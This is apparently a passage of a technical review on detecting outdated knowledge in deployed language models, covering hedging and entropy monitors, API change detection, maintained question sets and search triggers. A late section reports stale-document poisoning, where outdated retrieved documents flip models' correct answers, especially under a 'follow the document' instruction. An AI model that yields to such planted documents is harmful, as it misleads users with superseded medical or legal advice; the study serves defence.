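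| Model | Average error in estimated accuracy, science and mathematics | Correlation with true accuracy | Correlation with the judge's scores on user requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 points | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 points | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 points | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 points | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 points | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 points | 0.98 | −0.22 |

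The estimates for a group could be accurate even when the classifier was close to chance at telling individual right answers from wrong ones. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro suggest that the errors on individual answers largely cancel in the average. A signal with a low AUROC may therefore still be useful for monitoring groups, as long as its errors are random. The errors from confident stale answers don't cancel, because they all push the estimate in the same direction.

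For Ministral 3 3B, good results on science and mathematics did not carry over to user requests. Only four of the nine models had a clear correlation with the judge, and even those correlations are imprecise because they are based on just 11 categories. For Gemma 3 4B, the correlation was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.94. The judge's scores are also an imperfect measure of quality. If the judge's own knowledge is outdated, the classifier will learn the judge's mistakes.

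The newer, more elaborate method wasn't clearly better than average thresholded confidence. With maximum entropy as the score, the newer method had a median error of 13 points across all combinations of training sets, compared with 8 for average thresholded confidence. The two were about equal in the setup with one easy and one difficult set. The newer method's advantage is that it can learn from graded scores as well as right-or-wrong labels.

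An estimation error of 3 to 15 points is large compared with the effect of most outdated facts. In the football example, replacing the coach raised the error rate by one point. An estimate that is always off by the same amount could still show changes, but these tests give no evidence that the error stays constant as questions change. The tests compared benchmarks and categories that vary mainly in subject and difficulty, not earlier periods with later ones.

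### When the right answers arrive later

Some services do learn how risky an answer was after giving it. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, study a system that uses this feedback to keep errors at a chosen rate. Before each answer, the system sets an upper limit on its risk, based on past risks. If the limit is too high, the system can abstain, search for information or ask for a review. Once the actual risk is known, the system records a violation (err_t = 1) if it was above the limit, and otherwise err_t = 0. It then updates the level α_t, which determines the next limit:

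α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t).

Here α is the target violation rate and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, each violation lowers the level by 0.018, which raises the next limit. Each answer without a violation raises the level by 0.002. One violation in ten answers therefore leaves the level where it started. This keeps the long-run violation rate close to 10% for any sequence of questions.

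The full method also gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, and relies on recent prompts when none do. This weighting added very little. In the main tests, the full method's violation rate after a change was within 0.55 percentage points of a simpler method's when their limits were equally strict on average. The feedback update mattered much more. Removing it on artificial streams raised the violation rate after a change from 9.0% to 21.4%.

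Opoku and Banahene also tested whether a prompt's difference from earlier prompts predicted violations. The AUROC was 0.51 on general-knowledge questions and 0.43 to 0.44 on prompts for toxic text. At the boundaries between groups of prompts, larger jumps in this difference tended to be followed by fewer violations. They conclude that the measure indicates how new a prompt is and should not serve as an alarm.

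This suggests caution about alarms for unfamiliar prompts in general, though the experiments used only small models. It also limits what the method can do for outdated knowledge. If the only feedback is user complaints, the system will record an unnoticed stale answer as a success, and the guarantee would then apply only to recorded errors.

An operator might instead pay people to check a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a judging model, which considerably shortens the average time before an alarm. The researchers simulated the decline by adding harder questions after a certain point, so the test does not show how well the method works when the judge has the same outdated facts as the model.

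The studies of SHIFT-JEV, Entropy Sentinel and PromptShift-CRC rearranged, mixed or compared fixed datasets whose correct answers stayed the same, and none tested its method as real time passed. Their detection rates therefore apply to changes in subject, difficulty or label frequency, and are weak evidence of how well the methods would detect facts changing while a model is in use.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

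A monitor can detect that hedging has increased without indicating why. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists changes in the prompts, model, search system, tools, user feedback and refusal rules as possible causes. An increase can be divided into two parts. If m₀(x) and m₁(x) are the average signals for prompt x before and after, the change in the overall average is

S₁ − S₀ = Σₓ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)] · m₀(x) + Σₓ P₁(x) · [m₁(x) − m₀(x)].

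The first sum comes from changes in the traffic. The second comes from changes in how the system answers the same prompts, and is zero if the model and its settings have not changed.

Operators can't assume that the second sum is zero just because they haven't changed anything. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial model endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested the log-probabilities of a single token to look for unusual jumps. The paper concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. To avoid false alarms, it counted a change only when the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. Still, for most of the endpoints, nobody could confirm what had happened.

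The checks are cheap enough to run continuously. In a test with known changes, they achieved an AUROC of 0.915 at an estimated $0.14 a year, compared with 0.878 and $332 for a method that reruns benchmark questions. For services that don't provide log-probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses inputs chosen so that a small change in the model is likely to alter the output. This method needs only the output text and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method of its kind.

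These checks show whether the model has changed, but not whether the change affects hedging. To test that, the operator can send control prompts, a fixed set of questions whose correct answers don't change, at regular intervals with the same settings. Sending them with and without the live system prompt helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in the instructions.

| Cause | Control prompts without the system prompt | Control prompts with the live system prompt | Live traffic |
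|---|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | Signal changes | Signal changes | Signal changes |
| The operator edits the system prompt | No change | Signal changes | Signal changes |
| Users ask harder questions, or new groups of users arrive | No change | No change | Signal changes |
| Users ask about new concepts | No change | No change | Signal changes |
| A fact changes but the questions stay the same | No change | No change | No change |

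The table shows the typical pattern, but real cases can be less clear. A model update may affect only subjects that the control prompts don't cover. If the system prompt contains today's date, the signal could change a little every day, so one version of the controls should keep the date fixed. Deployments with search tools need a similar comparison with the tools on and off.

Because the control prompts stay the same, the operator can compare each answer with the model's earlier answer to the same prompt. Suppose the model hedged on 25 of 500 control prompts last month and hedges on 35 today. A test that treats the two sets of answers as separate samples gives p = 0.18, so the difference could easily be chance. But suppose 12 prompts changed from unhedged to hedged and only two changed the other way. If random sampling were the only cause, changes in both directions would be equally likely,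 and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

Kaplan (2026) uses paired comparisons of this kind in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan first tests them on two samples from the same model to show how large a difference can arise when nothing has changed. Kaplan also cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. In Kaplan's own experiments, most of the noise came from the tested model and less from the judge, so adding questions was more useful than finding a better judge. But paraphrases of one question count as a single question because their answers are correlated.

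These experiments concern changes in a model's behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, rather than in its factual knowledge, but one result could still matter for control prompts. After training on harmful advice, a reasoning model's answers looked almost unchanged with reasoning turned on but clearly different with it turned off. If live users get answers without reasoning, the control prompts should run without it too.

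The operator should also keep the control prompts private. As *GPF-LiveNews* (2026) explains, a fixed public set gradually becomes less useful as developers build and test their models with it. A provider's next update might then do better on the control prompts than on similar questions from users.

### Separating new subjects from difficult ones

If the control prompts show no change, a change in the traffic probably caused the alarm. The operator can check for new groups of users by comparing only customers who were already present in the reference window, and by analyzing each language separately. Comparing questions of the same type and topic reduces the effect of difficulty. This is especially important for methods like Entropy Sentinel, which work because entropy rises on difficult questions. For example, a rise during exam season may come from harder questions and have nothing to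 do with the model's cutoff.

What remains could be new concepts or old subjects that the model learned little about. To separate these, the operator can write matched questions about old but obscure subjects. For example, a question about the new coach's previous club could be matched with the same question about someone who coached a minor club ten years before the cutoff. Both questions should have the same wording and expected form of answer. Neither should mention a year, because some models refuse when they see a recent date.

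Suppose the model hedges on 60% of questions about new coaches, 50% of those about obscure older coaches and 5% of those about famous ones. Rarity could then explain 45 of the 55 percentage points between the new and the famous coaches, leaving 10 for novelty. By the formula above, detecting that 10-point difference would take about 385 questions in each group, far more than the 28 answers that were enough to raise the alarm.

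In Kazei's tests of Qwen3-1.7B, refusals distinguished between facts from after the cutoff and obscure older facts, but log-probability did not. The years named in the newer questions may have contributed to this result.

Matching new subjects with obscure older ones can only be approximate, since even an obscure older subject has some mentions in the training data and a new one has none. If the signals are similar for both, the operator can look up when the names in the live questions first appeared, because a name that dates from after the cutoff is new to the model regardless of the entropy of its answers.

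## Testing for staleness directly

The signals described so far come from the model and its users. If a club replaces its coach and users keep asking who coaches it, these signals don't change, so an operator needs outside information to detect that the model's answer is outdated. One source is a list of questions whose answers somebody keeps up to date.

### Questions with maintained answers

FreshQA, which AbstentionBench used for changed facts, is such a list. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) sorted its 600 questions into four types.

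| Type | When the answer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | Which breed of dog was Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | What is Brad Pitt's most recent film? |
| False-premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He wasn't allowed to play.) |

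The writers recorded the year each answer last changed and a web page that supports it. Each question also has a date for its next review. The researchers left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week, because nobody could keep them current.

They scored answers in two ways. Relaxed scoring considers only the main answer, while strict scoring requires every claim in the response to be true and up to date. Under strict scoring, an answer with a cutoff disclaimer counts as correct only if the fact has clearly not changed. An operator who wants to test a hedge counter should therefore record hedges separately from correctness.

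Outdated knowledge can also produce a correct answer by luck. When Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, "Succession" was the most recent winner of the Emmy for best drama series, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could have answered correctly. A test question can reveal outdated knowledge only if the old and new answers differ.

An operator could build a similar set for a single subject. For 400 football clubs, each entry would contain a question in users' own words, the current coach, the starting date, the previous coach, an official source and a review date. If coaches stay for two years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, the share of clubs with a new coach t years after the model's cutoff is

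1 − e^(−t/2).

After six months this is 22%, or about 88 of the 400 clubs, and the remaining 312 or so serve as controls. This set shows which of a model's older facts are now wrong, whereas dated news questions like those in LLMLagBench show where its knowledge ends.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) provides a script that does part of the upkeep by periodically retrieving sources and updating the answers. Such a script can pick up an old page, so a person should confirm each change. With 400 clubs, there would be only about four changes a week to confirm.

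Sources can also disappear or block automatic copying. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) could automatically save only 39 of the 87 official medical pages behind their test questions. They keep a fixed version of the whole set for each evaluation and log later changes, so an old test can be repeated exactly.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

With a maintained question set, an operator can measure how many outdated answers a hedging or entropy monitor catches. The operator puts every question to the live system, compares the answers with the old and new facts, and notes which answers the monitor flags. The operator should count invented answers separately, because they tend to have higher entropy and including them would make the monitor look better at finding outdated facts than it is.

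The counts in this table are hypothetical.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The monitor's sensitivity is 30/100, or 30%, and its false-alarm rate is 40/400, or 10%. With only 100 stale answers, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 22% to 40%. Adding more unchanged facts would not narrow this interval.

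In this test, 30 of the 70 flags (43%) are justified. Stale answers are rarer in live traffic, so the share of justified flags would be much lower there, for example 6% if 2% of answers were stale.

Because the model is fixed, the operator doesn't need to run the whole test again when a fact changes. Suppose another 20 clubs replace their coaches, and the monitor had flagged the model's answers about two of them. Those 20 answers move from the bottom row to the top row and keep their flags. Sensitivity falls to 32/120, or 27%, and the false-alarm rate stays at 38/380, or 10%. (If the system prompt contains today's date, the operator does need to repeat the test, since the answers may differ.)

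Among facts the model had right at its cutoff, a monitor's sensitivity can exceed its false-alarm rate only if its flags are more common on facts that later changed. A model that hedges more about coaches than about capital cities would meet this condition even if its hedging didn't help identify which coaches have left. The operator can check for this by making a separate table for each type of fact.

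In tests from April 2023, Vu and colleagues found that GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of questions with fast-changing answers, and ChatGPT refused 16%. In another test from that year, GPT-4 abstained on 95% of questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also on 79% of those whose answers had not. Abstention was therefore highly sensitive to changed answers, but it was almost no evidence that a particular fact had changed.

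### Predicting how long a fact stays true

The second GPT-4 test comes from Zhang and Choi's *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023). They wanted to show users more clearly which answers had expired, so they trained a small language model to predict how long a fact will remain true. They built its training examples from news reports that mention durations and from the time between successive answers in Wikidata, such as one coach's start date and the next one's.

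The model assigns probabilities to 13 possible durations. If D is the duration, m is the time since the question-answering model's training and c is that model's confidence in its answer, the adjusted confidence is

c′ = c · P(D ≥ m).

Suppose a model is 95% confident in the old coach's name 18 months after its training, and the predictor gives a 40% chance that a coach stays at least that long. The adjusted confidence is 0.95 · 0.40 = 0.38. Entropy would be low because the model is confident, so it would not show that the answer may be outdated. The adjusted confidence keeps falling as time passes, even if the question and answer stay the same.

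Zhang and Choi tested the method on 322 questions, 157 of which had new answers by 2021. They used T5, which answers from its weights, and DPR, which reads passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Both systems had learned answers from 2018.

| System | Adjustment to confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | None | 0.265 | 0.766 |
| T5 | Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.757 |
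| T5 | Predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.765 |
| T5 | Perfect knowledge of which answers changed | 0.116 | 0.749 |
| DPR | None | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| DPR | Same reduction for every answer | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| DPR | Predicted duration | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| DPR | Perfect knowledge of which answers changed | 0.172 | 0.708 |

Predicted durations roughly halved the calibration error. But reducing all confidence scores by the same amount achieved 63% of this improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR, so much of the benefit came from being less confident in general. The predictions hardly helped rank correct answers above wrong ones. Even perfect knowledge of the changes slightly lowered T5's AUROC, so some of the answers it discarded must have been right.

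The method was more useful for deciding when to look something up. T5 answered alone if its answer was more likely than not to still be true, and otherwise DPR answered using a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The combination got 20.5% of questions right, compared with 17.4% for T5 alone and 19.6% for always using the newer Wikipedia. It answered only about three more questions correctly than always looking things up, but it needed to look up only 45.7% of the questions.

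Zhang and Choi's method ignores when a fact became true. This matters little if a coach is equally likely to leave at any time. But a governor with three years left in a four-year term is much more likely to be in office two years later than one with three months left. Facts can also change earlier than expected. If two clubs have similar histories and only one has dismissed its coach, the method reduces confidence in both answers equally.

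Later work often looks only at whether an answer can change, without estimating when. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* asked models this directly, and the drift probe may estimate something similar from hidden states. All these methods estimate the risk that a fact has changed, but confirming the change requires a current source.

### Comparing answers with current sources

A maintained list covers only the facts that someone thought to include. To cover more, an operator can sample real factual questions each week and have the model answer each one twice, once closed-book and once from current sources. Another model can compare the meanings of the two answers, as in semantic entropy. The share of pairs that differ is the disagreement rate.

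The disagreement rate can rise even when users ask the same questions as before, because the sources have changed. Suppose 30% of sampled questions concern facts that last two years on average, and the model had them all right at its cutoff. By the same formula as for the coaches, 6.6% of its answers will be outdated after six months and 11.8% after a year. A gradual rise like this suggests normal ageing, whereas a sudden increase for one name could come from a news event or an unreliable web page.

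Not every disagreement comes from an outdated answer. In a hypothetical sample of 200 questions with 30 disagreements, a person might find that 12 of the closed-book answers used to be correct, 10 were never correct, and 8 were still correct but conflicted with a faulty search result. The stale rate would then be 6%, whereas counting every disagreement as stale would give 15%. The person would have to check only the 30 pairs that disagreed, rather than all 200 answers.

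The method depends on the quality of the search. Kale tested this in August 2026 with 288 questions about facts that had changed, such as who now heads a company. The models could use their providers' built-in search tools up to twice per question. For comparison, Kale also tested them with a separate pipeline based on Google Search.

| Model | Correct with built-in search | Correct with the separate pipeline |
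|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Most failures with built-in search came from poor queries and poor choices of source, not from misuse of the text the models found. An operator who wants to check answers should therefore probably use a separate search pipeline instead of the model's own tool. If a search returns an old page, both answers may name the old coach, and the comparison will show agreement.

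The results for Sonnet 4.6 may even make it look slightly better than it is. Kale lists February 2025 as the date after which the facts changed, but this model's training data runs until January 2026, so it may already have learned some of the new answers.

### When uncertainty triggers a search

Many services search the web during a conversation, and some use the model's uncertainty to decide when. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for this called FLARE. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token falls below a probability threshold, the system searches using a query based on the draft. Otherwise, it keeps the draft.

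If the old coach's name has a probability of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.6, the system does not search. It relies on much the same signal as an entropy monitor, so it tends to miss the same answers. Elbadry and colleagues claim that using their drift probe as the trigger gives comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but they report no figures.

Lowering the uncertainty threshold helps only to a degree. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), lower thresholds led to more searches and slightly better results. But a threshold low enough to catch confident stale answers would also trigger searches for many questions the model already answers correctly.

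Most comparisons of triggers test how well they find questions the model can't answer, which is a different problem from detecting staleness. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 general uncertainty measures with eight methods designed for deciding when to search. The general measures performed about as well and needed less computation. On a different kind of data, all of the methods became much worse at recognising what the model knew.

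Guo and colleagues tested search triggers on 500 questions from each of five standard datasets. Their model trained to state its confidence did better than FLARE and a similar method, DRAGIN, with far fewer searches. However, the datasets have fixed reference answers, so a confident stale answer still counts as correct if the fact has changed since the dataset was written. The comparison therefore can't show which trigger is best at catching such answers.

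Search also changes the signals that an operator monitors. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions extracted from a GPT-4.1 model. The instructions list time-sensitive subjects and low confidence as separate reasons to search, and tell the model to search whenever it would otherwise refuse because its knowledge might be outdated. With such instructions, as more users ask about new things, searches could rise while the refusal rate stays low, so operators should count both.

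Entropy needs separate reference values for answers with and without search. According to *Know Before You Fetch* (2026), earlier work found that adding documents at every turn of a conversation can increase a model's uncertainty.

### A separate check for time-sensitive questions

A system can catch some confident stale answers by checking whether the question is time-sensitive before it considers the model's confidence. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed a system (UAR) that makes four checks in order:

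1. If the user asks for a search, the system searches.
2. If the request needs no factual knowledge, it doesn't.
3. If the answer may change over time, it searches.
4. Otherwise, it searches only if the model seems not to know the answer.

The question "Who coaches the club?" triggers a search at the third step, before the model's confidence is considered. Each check is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt as input, so it adds almost no computation.

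The table compares UAR with three earlier methods based on Llama 2 7B models. Half of the questions in the time-sensitivity test had answers that change over time, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Main reason to search | Correct decisions on time sensitivity | FreshQA questions searched | Correct answers on FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Low token probability | 53.7% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
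| Self-RAG | The request needs facts | 47.5% | 51.2% | 44.9% |
| SKR | A classifier predicts that the model doesn't know | 76.6% | 39.3% | 48.8% |
| UAR | The four checks | 86.7% | 78.5% | 59.7% |
| Search every time | None | Not applicable | 100% | 65.4% |

FLARE's decisions were close to chance, as expected if confidence is mostly unrelated to whether an answer can change. UAR did much better on this test, but its answer accuracy was only two percentage points higher than FLARE's with this model and five points higher with the 13B version. Searching every time gave the best results on FreshQA.

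UAR's time classifier alone was 99.4% accurate on the time-sensitivity test. This probably overstates its ability, because its changeable training examples came from one dataset and its stable ones from another, so it could have learned the datasets' different styles. UAR did not search for more than a fifth of the questions in FreshQA, which it was not trained on.

Commercial models also seem to rely partly on wording. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave models 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran searches on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only two of the 200 questions about well-known facts. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, but answered 38 of those correctly. On 90 of the others, it chose "not enough information" although it could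 have searched.

About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the 200 questions about well-known facts did. The researchers gave a model 1 point when it searched and answered correctly and generally −1 when it failed to search, then averaged the points into a score from −1 to 1. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without.

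These questions were about new events, whose details may look unfamiliar even without a date. Models might search less often for a question like "Who coaches the club?", which contains neither a time cue nor an unfamiliar name. The exact rates are also uncertain. The researchers ran each question once and did not check their method of detecting searches against the raw output. They could not reliably interpret the search data for two other models. Unlike other models, GPT-5 mini was not instructed to limit its searches.

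### Errors with search turned on

Access to search doesn't guarantee a current answer, as the Maduro denials showed. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* gives everyday examples from September 2026. The site's AI editor asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions and judged that ChatGPT got all five right, Gemini four and Claude two.

Claude, for example, said that the iPhone 17 series was Apple's newest, although Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Either it didn't search or the search didn't return the new information. Asked for the newest flagship Claude model, it named Claude Opus 5 and described Claude Fable 5.1 as part of a tier that was not yet broadly available. The editor considered this answer wrong, even though the chatbot had found recent information. It must have got the name Fable 5.1 from a search, because the article identifies its model as Claude 4.6,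 which is older.

Five questions are too few to show which chatbot is generally more up to date, and the article doesn't report which answers involved a search. An operator can see in the system's logs whether a search was run, and should record this when running a maintained question set. If the system gives stale answers without searching, it needs a better trigger for searches, but if it gives them after searching, it needs better sources or better use of them.

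### Old documents that override correct answers

Searching can even make a correct answer wrong. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. They asked models each question without documents. If a model gave the current answer, they asked again with an outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is the share of these correct answers that became wrong.

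In one experiment, outdated medical documents changed 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's memory, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. An operator might add such an instruction to stop a model from relying on outdated memory, but it also makes outdated documents more harmful.

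With this instruction, poisoning rates ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and four subjects. Software questions were the least affected. Newer and more accurate models are not necessarily safer, since GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of cases, so they had no general difficulty using retrieved text.

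When a model's closed-book answer disagrees with search results, the model may have outdated knowledge, or it may know the new fact while the search has found an old page. An operator who treats every retrieved answer as correct would count the second case as a stale answer by the model. Uncertainty may not reveal the problem either, because *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that standard measures can fail to rise when a document contradicts the answer.

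A publication date on a document helps models less than a statement of when the document stopped applying. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and varied only the stated date of the question. The document was still valid on one date and outdated on the other, but the models' answers changed little. Once the prompt stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when the information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

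Ranking newer documents higher reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Without dates the benefit was small, and wrong dates could put outdated documents first. A document's age is only a rough guide to whether it still applies, because a club may keep the same coach for years or change coaches within a month. When an answer in the maintained question set changes, operators who manage their own document collection can mark every document that supports the old answer with the date on which that answer stopped being true.
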